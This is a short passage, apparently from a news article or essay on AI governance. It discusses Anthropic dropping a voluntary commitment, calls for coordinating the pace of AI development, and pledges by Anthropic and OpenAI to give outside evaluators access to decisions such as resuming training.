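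Anthropic dropped a condition, as happened with heritable editing, but it could do so without anyone else's agreement, and no law had required the original promise. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with that access could tell the public whether they agreed with a decision to resume training, even if the company still made it.
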